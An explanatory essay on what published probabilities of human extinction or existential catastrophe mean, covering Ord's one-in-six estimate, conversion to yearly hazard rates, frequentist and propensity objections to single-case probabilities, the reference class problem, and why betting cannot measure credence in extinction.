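# What a Percentage Chance of Human Extinction Means, and How It Can Be Used

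## What a stated chance of extinction says

People who study threats to humanity's survival often state the danger as a single percentage. The best-known figure comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the probability of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. The number made headlines, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) notes that an Australian politician was still citing it three years later. The figure looks much like a rain forecast, but it concerns something that can happen at most once, and there may be nobody left afterwards to check who was right.

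Ord gave humanity a five in six chance of reaching 2120 in good shape and a one in six chance of things going terribly wrong. Neither outcome would refute his estimate. A fair die also has a one in six chance of landing on three, so a single three doesn't show that a die is loaded. Only an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% could be proved false by what happens. Before asking whether one in six is right, it makes sense to ask exactly what Ord was claiming, and the answer depends on details that people usually leave out when they repeat the figure.

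### What an estimate has to specify

The first detail is the event. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive, while existential catastrophe is a wider category. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Aird (2020), *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*), which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it similarly in *Existential Risk*, as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

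The word "premature" matters here. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and that it would be no disaster if our descendants gradually evolved into another species. She also lists cases in which people survive and the loss is still enormous. A war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level that never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime might take control of the whole world for good. To these Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add permanent disempowerment, in which people stay alive and perhaps prosperous but lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. (They give no probability for any of this.)

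An existential catastrophe is at least as probable as premature extinction, which is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe. It is also harder to recognise. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a global dictatorship has taken over. If "catastrophe" means that most of the future's value has been lost, the observer can't be certain that one has happened, because the regime might fall. She leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, which would let the observer call the takeover a catastrophe at once, but whether a catastrophe had happened would then depend on a judgement of probability.

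In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that he dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, not to the time when people die. For an asteroid, that might be the last day on which anyone could have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile enough food. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen in 2090 and kill nobody until 2300, and well-informed people in 2120 could disagree about whether it had happened.

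An estimate also needs a horizon, the period it covers, which can run to a fixed date or for a fixed number of years. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's probability of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%. That leaves a 30% chance of extinction, which is higher than Ord's 17% but comes to only about 7% per century if the risk is spread evenly, according to Aird (2020), who collected dozens of these estimates in a public database. The database gives no horizon for Bostrom's 2002 estimate of probably 25% or more, so it can't be compared with the others.

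A stated chance of extinction also depends on what people are expected to do about the danger. Ord's one in six already includes his expectation that near misses and better arguments will push humanity to act. Many readers take it to be the probability of disaster if the world carries on as it is, but Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for that case is about one in three. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably take out. "Business as usual" is hard to define, while an all-things-considered figure has to include a guess about whether people will follow the advice in the book that contains it.

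Finally, an estimate depends on what the person making it knew at the time. For example, Ord reports that the probability of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres across is about one in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most a hundredth of that in the coming century, because astronomers have found what they believe are all the asteroids of that size near Earth's orbit and plotted their paths. A person who knew only the long-run average and an astronomer who knew the orbits would give very different numbers, and both could be reporting their evidence correctly. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, means this sort of probability when he writes of our best current subjective estimate.

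### The best-known figures

Writers have interpreted the 50% figure from *Our Final Century*, the 2003 book by Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, in different ways. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* quotes the book as giving odds no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" will last to the end of the century. This is not a probability of extinction, since civilisations have fallen before and many people survived. Yet *The Economist* described the figure as a 50% risk of human extinction by 2100, in a passage that Rees's own research centre at Cambridge reproduced in a notice (CSER, *The Economist*, 2019). *Apocalypse Now*, by the philosopher A. C. Grayling, interpreted it as the probability of getting through the century without one or more major catastrophes.

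The publisher is partly to blame, since one version of the subtitle was *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. When Gizmodo asked Rees nearly ten years later whether the odds had changed, he said they were "about the same" and spoke of something that would significantly set back civilisation. A reader could consistently give that a 50% chance and extinction a 1% chance.

The 19% figure comes from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100, and the median for human extinction from all causes was 19%. Participants also gave probabilities for smaller disasters, and their answers depended heavily on the death toll. For nuclear war, the medians were 30% for at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion,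 and 1% for extinction. For the single biggest natural pandemic, they fell from 60% for at least a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction, so someone who quotes "the risk from pandemics" without specifying the death toll could be off by a factor of a thousand.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. One reason is that they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

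Ord's one in six summarises a table of separate hazards. Here it is beside the 2008 medians.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2020 to 2120 | 2008 survey: extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence ("unaligned" in Ord, "superintelligent" in the survey) | 1 in 10 | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics (survey: the single biggest) | 1 in 30 | 2% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | no question |
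| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 5% for nanotech weapons, 0.5% for an accident |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| All wars, nuclear ones included | no entry | 4% |
| Nuclear terrorism | no entry | 0.03% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | no question |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | no question |
| Natural pandemics (survey: the single biggest) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
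| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | no question |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | no question |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | no question |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 19% |

The two totals are almost the same, but neither is good support for the other. The survey covered a narrower event over a shorter period, which should have a lower probability. As Aird observes in a comment under his post, the conference participants were if anything more pessimistic than Ord. They also differed from him on individual risks. Their median for nuclear war is ten times his estimate, and their median for AI is half of his.

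Ord warns that the numbers in his table should indicate the right order of magnitude, but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. Aird thought even that range was suspiciously narrow for such a topic. He also couldn't tell whether "unaligned" AI covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also systems that obey a malicious owner, so it is somewhat unclear which event the AI estimate, the largest in the table, refers to.

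The entries are also too imprecise for much arithmetic. They add up to 19%, or a combined probability of about 18% if the hazards are independent, compared with the overall estimate of one in six (16.7%). This difference hardly matters when each entry could be off by a factor of three.

Nobody can tell from the numbers whether Rees and Ord really disagree. Ord more clearly disagrees with Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, whose figure in Aird's database is 1% for existential risk in the 21st century. The two figures cover roughly the same event, and their horizons differ by only twenty years, so most of the seventeenfold difference has to come from what the two men believe. Less famous estimates also differ in the events they cover. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* includes studies of extinction, the collapse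 of civilisation and lesser global catastrophes, and some that specify no severity at all.

### From a century to a year

One way to put estimates with different horizons on the same footing is to convert them into a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose that this rate is the same every year and call it *h*. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through a hundred years with probability (1 − *h*)^100. Ord's figure makes that five in six, so

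*h* = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018,

or about 0.18% a year, roughly one in 550. Simply dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived all the years before it. A century at 0.167% a year adds up to just 15.4%.

Aird gives a yearly rate of this kind for most of the estimates of total risk in his database. The 2008 median is 0.23% a year, Leslie's figure is 0.07% and Rees's is 0.71%. The conversion puts the estimates on the same time period, but they still refer to different events. Rees's 0.71% is a yearly rate for the end of our present civilisation, so it does not mean a risk of existential catastrophe four times Ord's.

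The constant rate is an assumption, and Ord's own views contradict it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he doesn't really think AI or engineered pandemics, his two largest specific risks, could cause an existential catastrophe next year, though they could well do so over the next hundred. So his hazard rate must start low and climb. Suppose it rises in a straight line from zero to about 0.36% a year at the end of the century. The total risk is still one in six, but the risk over the first ten years is 0.18%, compared with 1.8% at a constant rate. That tenfold difference matters to anyone planning for the next decade, and they can't tell from the one-in-six figure which rate is right.

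The rate also can't be extended past 2120 with any confidence. At 0.18% a year, the risk over five centuries would be about 60%. Ord expects that humanity will either reduce the danger or fail to survive it, and that the present period of high risk can last a handful of centuries at most. His later *The Precipice Revisited* describes how four of the biggest risks had changed.

A constant rate is easier to defend for natural hazards, because volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts don't depend on technology or politics. Ord relies on it to argue that natural risk must be small. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and the probability of lasting that long would be around two in a billion if the risk were 1% per century.

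### Meaning, checking and use

Even when the event, horizon, assumptions and information are all specified, the estimate is a single-case probability, which means it applies to one particular event rather than a class of repeated ones. A weather forecaster will give a "one in six" chance of rain on many days, so anyone can count how often it then rained. With extinction, as Stern puts it, there would be no room for repeats. Philosophers disagree about whether such an event can have a probability at all, and if so in what sense.

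People tend to confuse three questions about a stated chance of extinction: whether it means anything, whether anyone can check it, and whether it is useful. A commenter on Aird's post argued that Ord's list contains too few events to test him on, and concluded that it's "basically meaningless" to say whether he is accurate. Moving from "we can't check this" to "this is meaningless" requires an argument, because many claims are clear but impossible to check, such as a claim about exactly how many people were alive on a particular morning in 5000 BC.

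A stated chance can be useful even if nobody can ever check it. Ord gave numbers because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about the danger and only call it "serious". That word could describe a one in a million risk, which he says is still worth a seatbelt, or a far higher one. His table at least shows readers which he had in mind. Stern, a data scientist who dislikes careless talk of probability, sees a different use. He suspects that one in six has about the right psychological effect on the public, whereas one in 100 might seem small enough to ignore and one in three might cause panic. However, an invented number could have the same effect.

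## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

An invented number might frighten people into action, but it wouldn't tell them anything about the danger. Some critics think the same goes for every stated chance of extinction, Ord's included, because an event that can happen only once has no probability to report. Their argument has two premises:

1. A probability is the frequency of an outcome in a series of similar events.
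2. Human extinction doesn't belong to any series of similar events.

If both are true, human extinction has no probability. This objection is more serious than saying that the estimates are unreliable, because it would mean that there is no correct figure to estimate. One in six would then be no more or less accurate than one in six million.

### Two versions of the argument

In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises limited probability theory to mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. He refused to apply it to isolated facts, such as whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth.

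On his account, a probability belongs to a "collective", an endless sequence of observations. To find the probability that a man of 40 will die within a year, we observe a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and write down a one for each man who reaches 41 and a zero for each who doesn't. The proportion of zeros settles down as the list gets longer, and the probability is the value it would approach if the list never ended. The list also has to be irregular, so that nobody can change the proportion by selecting places with a rule based only on earlier results, just as no gambler can beat a roulette wheel by waiting for a run of reds.

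The probability of death is therefore a property of the whole list. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes, von Mises wrote that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person, however much we know about his health. The words "for us" limit the claim to his technical definition. In his lecture he compared "probability" with "energy", which physicists define precisely while everyone else uses it loosely, and he didn't expect a technical definition to cover everyday speech. So his argument shows only that an extinction estimate isn't a probability in his sense. A critic who calls the estimate meaningless also has to rule out the other senses.

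The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) noticed a further problem. On von Mises's definition, it is meaningless to ask how probable it is that a Mr Smith, who turned 40 in 1937, will live to 41. Von Mises argued for this by pointing out that Smith is both an Englishman and a European, that survival statistics differ between such groups, and that nothing singles out one group as the right one. Broad thought this argument was relevant to a different point, and he seems to be right, because belonging to many groups with different figures would give Smith too many probabilities rather than none.

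In 2026 the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* made a similar case against "P(doom)", the nickname for a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The essay starts with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but no such calculation is possible for extinction because there is no set of similar events to count. People's figures for P(doom) range from 0% to more than 99%.

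Unlike von Mises, the Cosmos Institute accepts that probability can also mean a person's degree of belief, and that every P(doom) is a degree of belief. It objects that a degree of belief "can't be wrong about the world" and so gives us no information about it. But claims that nobody can check aren't always empty, as the example of the population in 5000 BC showed.

The essay also makes a concession that undermines its demand for a series of similar events. If a superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) gives a 17% chance of a ceasefire in some war, the Cosmos Institute thinks the number is useful because the same forecaster gives 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happen. Those events could be elections or trade deals, with only the forecaster in common. So a one-off event can have a useful probability. The remaining objection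 is that extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because nobody has a track record on extinctions.

### Whether a probability is a frequency

The simplest defense of the first premise is finite frequentism, which defines the probability of heads as the number of heads divided by the number of actual tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some odd consequences of this view. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads, though an unmeasured coin still has a diameter. A coin tossed once has a probability of landing heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape. Any coin tossed an odd number of times must be biased, since it can't land heads exactly half the time.

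The same problem arises with extinction. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the frequency of extinction so far is zero, but that doesn't mean extinction is impossible. If we count only the present century, the frequency will be 0 or 1, and we can't know which until the century is over. Neither way of counting gives a useful estimate of the chance of extinction.

Von Mises avoided these results by making his sequences infinite. The probability of heads is then the proportion of heads there would be if someone tossed the coin for ever. But any finite run of tosses is consistent with any proportion in the infinite run, so strictly speaking nobody could ever learn a probability. The proportion also depends on the order of the results. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we count in the usual order, but only a quarter are if we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11,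 4 and so on. Finally, every actual population is finite, so the theory gives a probability of death no more meaning for a million people than for Mr Smith.

To the objection that infinite sequences don't exist, von Mises replied that infinite straight lines don't exist either, yet geometry is still useful. This is a fair defence when we have already observed a long part of the sequence, as when we throw a die ten thousand times and imagine more throws. We have no such record for extinction, so we have to imagine the whole century happening again and again.

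The statistician Philip Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this "metaphysical" probability and finds it closer to science fiction than to science, since we only observe one universe. He does think it can help people picture a number. In a survey he cites, researchers asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant, and a young woman in Athens answered that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. As a definition, though, the picture leaves out the most important part, which is how the starting points of the reruns differ. If every rerun of the century starts the same way, they may all end the same way. If the starting points vary, we have to specify how much and how often, which already requires probabilities.

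Frequencies are better understood as evidence about probabilities. If a fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten, we call the result misleading because we think the coin's probability of landing heads differs from that frequency. We couldn't say this if probability and frequency were the same thing. Someone who treats frequencies as evidence can still care a great deal about them and object that Ord had few to go on.

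### One person in many classes

Human extinction, like every event, can be grouped with many different sets of past cases, called reference classes. To estimate its probability from a frequency, we have to choose which class to take the frequency from, and the difficulty of choosing is called the reference class problem.

Dawid asks what "the risk" is that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Suppose Sam is 50, smokes, and runs. Here are invented figures for 100,000 people his age.

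| Class of 50-year-olds | People | Deaths within a year | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Smokers | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0% |
| Runners | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Smokers who run | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

Sam belongs to all four classes, and all four frequencies are correct. His risk seems five times as high when we class him as a smoker as when we class him as a runner. We could use the bottom row because it takes account of everything we've said about him, but there are always more details to add. Perhaps his father died young of heart disease, and only 40 of the thousand smokers who run share that history. If one of those 40 died, the frequency is 2.5%, but it would be zero if that person had survived. Each detail we add shrinks the class and makes the figure less stable, until Sam is the only member and the frequency must be either 0% or 100%.

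Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the value the figure would reach if it settled down before then. He sees no reason to expect that it would settle, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because we run out of people who match Sam.

Sometimes we can't choose between classes by taking the narrowest. Another of Dawid's examples is a student about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate the chance of failing from how often this student fails other exams, say 10%, or from how often other students fail statistics, say 40%. Neither class is narrower than the other, and it's far from obvious how to combine the two figures.

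Extinction this century presents much the same choice. We can look at humanity's record in earlier centuries, all of which it survived, or at the record of other human species, such as the Neanderthals, all of which have died out. The Cosmos Institute offers three more ways to classify extinction by AI: as a new technology going wrong, as a species-level catastrophe, or as an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence. Each suggests a different probability. Offering these classes doesn't fit well with the essay's statement that extinction clearly has no reference class. Presumably it means that no class is good enough, which is a judgement about evidence and a matter of degree.

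### Hájek's argument

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem only for the frequency theory, and often as a fatal one. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of all the main rival theories also face it.

The classical theory of probability counts equally likely cases. If we toss two coins, we can list three outcomes (no heads, one head, two heads) or four (by keeping track of which coin is which). The probability of two heads is 1/3 on the first list and 1/4 on the second, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence we include. On the propensity theory, a probability depends on which features of a situation we count as part of the set-up. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree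 of belief still has to decide which past cases should influence the belief.

Some versions of these theories do avoid this problem. For example, we could accept any beliefs a person holds, as long as they are consistent. But Hájek thinks these versions avoid the problem by leaving too much out, and that they don't make clear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions.

Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional, the probability of one thing given another. Sam's risk is 1% given that he's a 50-year-old smoker and 0.2% given that he's a 50-year-old runner. These figures don't conflict, and there is no single figure for Sam's risk apart from such conditions. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which conditional probability to rely on when we have to act.

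The Cosmos Institute cites Hájek in support of its case against P(doom), but his argument applies just as well to Graunt's figures. A particular child born in London in 1662 might also have been a girl with rich parents and a healthy older brother, and her chances depend on which of these facts we take into account. Because Hájek's argument raises the same problem for every probability of a single event, it can't show that extinction estimates are worse than the rest.

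### Tomorrow's rain and this patient's prognosis

Anyone who thinks that one-off probabilities are meaningless has to say the same about the chance of rain tomorrow, because tomorrow will happen only once. The standard reply is that the forecast describes a class of days. According to the survey that Dawid cites, meteorologists take a 30% chance of rain to mean that rain follows in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. But no two days are alike in every respect, so someone has to decide which similarities count. A person wondering whether to take an umbrella also wants to know about tomorrow rather than about days like it.

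The same is true in medicine. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she had had a preventive double mastectomy because her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a genetic testing company, whose website listed a risk of up to 87% by the age of 70 for carriers of certain faulty genes. This is a frequency in a group. If probabilities of single events are meaningless, it wasn't the probability that Jolie herself would get the disease.

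A strict frequentist might accept this and add that a group's frequency is a sensible guide for its members. That seems right, but the frequentist is then using the figure to decide how seriously Jolie should take the danger of cancer, which is what most people mean by her probability of getting it. If using the figure this way is acceptable for Jolie, we need some other reason to rule out doing the same for humanity.

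The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposes that doctors treat the probability in an individual case as a degree of belief, or credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this doesn't solve the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations should go into the judgement. Calling the number a belief may give it a meaning, but the doctor still has to decide whether to base it on data about smokers or data about runners.

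Rain differs from extinction in that weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single individual. Forecasters of extinction get no such help. But a doctor whose patient has an extremely rare disease doesn't get much either. As a disease gets rarer, we'd say that she has less evidence for her prognosis, not that the prognosis loses its meaning.

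### Whether this century has a chance of ending in extinction

Like the frequency theory, the propensity theory holds that probabilities exist in the world, regardless of what anybody believes. Physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and they seem to mean the individual atom. To make sense of such statements, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce a certain result.

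The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of the propensity theory. Popper originally used "propensity" to mean the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce results with a certain frequency. A fair die, for example, has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long run of throws. This version doesn't help with extinction, since we can't repeat the century. Popper later attached propensities to the whole physical situation on a single occasion, so that the die has a weak tendency, of strength one in six, to land on three this time.

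On this later version, the world as it stood in 2020 had a tendency of some definite strength to end in existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and Ord's one in six is an estimate of that strength. His estimate would then be right or wrong even if nobody ever found out which. That is an attractive result, and many people probably mean the strength of this tendency when they ask for the "real" risk.

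We know very little about propensities. Critics compare them to the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's play, where a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test a statement about a single-case propensity. David Lewis gave a rule for using chances, roughly that anyone who learns the chance of an event should believe to that degree that it will happen. But as Dawid points out, the rule doesn't help us find out what the chance is.

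Determinism makes it even harder to give a one-off event a probability. If the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that will happen, then whether humanity will survive the century is already settled, and the chance of extinction seems to be either 0 or 1. Asteroids are a good illustration because their orbits are so predictable. Either a ten-kilometre asteroid is on course to hit the Earth this century or none is, and Ord's figure of one in 1.5 million for an average century doesn't measure any randomness in the asteroid's motion.

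Lewis accepted that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1, and so does Jonathan Schaffer. Barry Loewer and Jenann Ismael disagree. Loewer builds on another idea of Lewis's, that the laws of nature are whatever appears in the summary of the universe's whole history that best balances simplicity, information and fit to the facts. Such a summary can include a probability distribution over the ways the universe might have started, even if everything after the start is determined. Physicists use a distribution like this to explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Loewer thinks the result is a probability map of the entire universe, which would include a probability of human extinction this century. To calculate it, we'd have to consider every microscopic arrangement of matter that fits what we know about the world today, so it's hard to see how his theory could help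 anyone who wants a number.

If the world isn't deterministic, human extinction this century may well have a chance strictly between 0 and 1, but that chance could be far from any reasonable estimate. It might be 2% or 90%, depending on facts that nobody has discovered yet, such as how hard it is to make a certain virus. So Ord could claim at most that one in six is a fair guess given what he knew.

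Most of the risk in Ord's table comes from human actions, so it also matters whether future choices have chances. If decisions are physical processes in brains, they have chances as long as other physical processes do. Someone who believes that a free choice has no chance, not even zero, until a person makes it should say the same of extinction caused by free choices. Even then, the choices of large groups can be predictable, and insurers rely on this.

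Wroński (2020), in *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances*, argues that several chances can bear on the outcome of a single act, and that this resembles the reference class problem. For example, the chance that an officer launches a missile might be close to 0 or 1 given the exact state of his brain, but 5% given only his orders and the alarm on his screen. Wroński suggests that moral theories should use the higher-level chance, which leaves out the fine detail. Forecasters could hardly do otherwise, since they don't have that detail.

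Choices cause another difficulty, because people react to what has already happened. Dawid describes an urn that contains one red ball and one green ball. Each time we draw a ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. In the long run the proportion of red draws settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws have a large effect on where. The probability of red on the first draw is still 1/2. A civilisation that becomes more careful or more reckless after each near miss might be a bit like this urn. Its long-run frequency of disasters could be a very poor guide to the danger now, because that frequency depends partly on what has yet to happen.

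### Groups and individuals

Dawid sorts theories of probability into "groupist" ones, on which a probability belongs to a collection of cases, and "individualist" ones, on which it belongs to a particular case. Graunt's 36 in 100 describes a group, while the odds at which a forecaster would bet on rain tomorrow concern an individual day. An extinction estimate can only be individualist, because there is just one humanity. The same is true of many findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 2013, for example, the panel said that human influence was "extremely likely", meaning at least 95% probable, to be the main cause of recent warming, which has happened only once.

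It's easy to get confused when moving between long-run frequencies and the probability of a single event. A group of psychologists considered a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They calculated that the player could expect to win between 74% and 76% of 10,000 deals, but that for a single deal the margin of error ran from 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects the single-deal range because one deal can only be a win or a loss, and the probability of a win is 75%, the same as in the long run. By the same reasoning, if an estimate of the chance of extinction is vague, that's because of what we don't know, not because extinction can happen only once.

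Dawid first tries to derive an individual's probability from a group's frequency. Suppose we have a list of students and know nothing that distinguishes them, so we consider every order of their results equally likely. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that we must then expect the failure rate to approach a fixed value in the long run, and that if we learned this value, we should adopt it as the probability that any given student will fail. This is a good reason to apply a group's frequency to one of its members, but only until we learn something relevant about that member, as we already have with Sam and with the present century.

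He then goes in the other direction, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individual cases and comparing them with what happens. The forecasts should match the frequencies overall and within any subset picked using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. This test is so demanding that if two forecasters with the same information both pass it, their probabilities must get closer together as the forecasts continue, so there seems to be a correct probability for each day after all.

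However, the result holds only in the limit. Forecasters could change any finite number of their forecasts to anything and still pass, so the result doesn't determine what any single forecast should be, including a forecast of extinction. No general method produces forecasts that are sure to pass, and the "correct" probabilities change when the forecasters get more information. The approach does allow probabilities between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, provided that the forecasters don't know the details that settle the outcome.

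Dawid doesn't think we can find out anybody's objective individual risk, because in his view "there are no such things". But he thinks it would be too extreme to stop talking about individual risk. People who use the term should explain what they mean, and he does so himself. To assess the risk that a prisoner will commit a violent act if released on parole, he would consider everything he knew about the prisoner and about other people, both like and unlike him, and then state the odds at which he would be willing to bet. The frequencies in various groups would influence his answer but not determine it.

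Under the frequency theory, his answer would be as meaningless as Ord's one in six. Yet the parole board would understand that he was telling them how strongly he expects violence, given what he knows. The frequency theory can't give an extinction estimate a meaning, but showing that Ord's number can't have this other kind of meaning would take a separate argument.

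## Probability as a degree of belief when no bet can be paid

Dawid would give the parole board a credence, or degree of belief, and Ord's one in six could be one too. But it isn't obvious what it means to believe something to degree one in six, or how anyone could tell that a person believes it to that degree rather than one in five.

De Finetti proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by their bets. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), reprinted on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, he wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared it to phlogiston, fairies and witches. He meant that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief. He also thought that such a concept was empty without a way to measure it, and betting prices can be measured.

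### Tickets and prices

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Anna has to name a price for it, and someone else then decides whether she buys or sells the ticket at that price. If her price is too high she may have to buy, and if it's too low she may have to sell, so she does best to name the price she thinks is fair. If that is 60 cents, her credence in rain is 60%.

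Suppose Anna also names 50 cents as her price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her prices were 60 and 30 cents, he would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would have to pay out $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Anna can avoid one only if her two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain have to add up to 100%. De Finetti derived the other basic laws of probability in the same way, and he called prices coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

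This definition doesn't work for human extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if everyone is dead by 2100 is worthless to its holder, who would not be alive to collect. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance would pay nothing for the ticket, and so would someone who gives it a 90% chance.

The opposite ticket pays $100 in 2100 if humanity survives. Anyone who cares only about worlds in which money can be spent will value it the same as an unconditional promise of $100 in 2100, whatever their credence in extinction. Both pay $100 if humanity survives, and nobody can spend the money from either if humanity dies out. Measured against the unconditional promise, the survival ticket therefore sells at full price and the extinction ticket at zero. By de Finetti's definition, these prices mean that everybody is certain humanity will survive. The prices are also coherent, so no bookmaker could exploit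 them.

An existential catastrophe that leaves survivors is slightly easier to bet on than extinction. People living under a global dictatorship could still settle a bet in principle, though they would have to agree that the regime was permanent, and money might not be worth much to them.

### Payment in advance

Someone who expects human extinction can still bet on it if the other side pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects the technology to destroy humanity. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then, and if Yudkowsky dies, his heirs take on the debt.

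To see what such a bet could tell us, suppose that a pessimist receives 1 now and has to repay *R* after *T* years if the world survives. Let *p* be her credence that it won't. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which she would swap money now for money later if she were sure of survival. A certain repayment of *R* would then cost her *R*/(1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money. She only expects to make it with probability 1 − *p*, so she breaks even when

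(1 − *p*) × *R* / (1 + *r*)^*T* = 1,

which gives

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*.

If her credence in the end of the world is higher than this, the bet is a good deal for her. For Yudkowsky, *R* is 2 and *T* is about 13. Caplan describes a later bet of the same form in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. This bet runs for less than four years, so its break-even credence is much higher than Yudkowsky's.

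| Real interest rate | Break-even credence, 13 years | Break-even credence, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

The result for the longer bet depends almost entirely on the interest rate. Caplan calls it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky. He rightly leaves the end of the world out of his calculation, because bonds bought with the $100 would be as useless after an apocalypse as Yudkowsky's promise. So if Caplan would otherwise have saved the money, we can't infer anything about his credence in extinction from his side of the bet.

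The same problem arises on the pessimist's side. *Doom loans*, a blog post about bets of this kind, shows that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is equivalent to borrowing at 7.18% a year. A bank loan also doesn't have to be repaid if everyone is dead, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank will choose whichever loan is cheaper, whatever her credence in extinction. If the bank charges 6%, anyone who wants to borrow $100 for 13 years would do better to borrow from Caplan, even if they were sure that humanity would survive. The formula works only if we know how the pessimist values money now against money later, apart from her fear of extinction, and we can't learn this from the bet.

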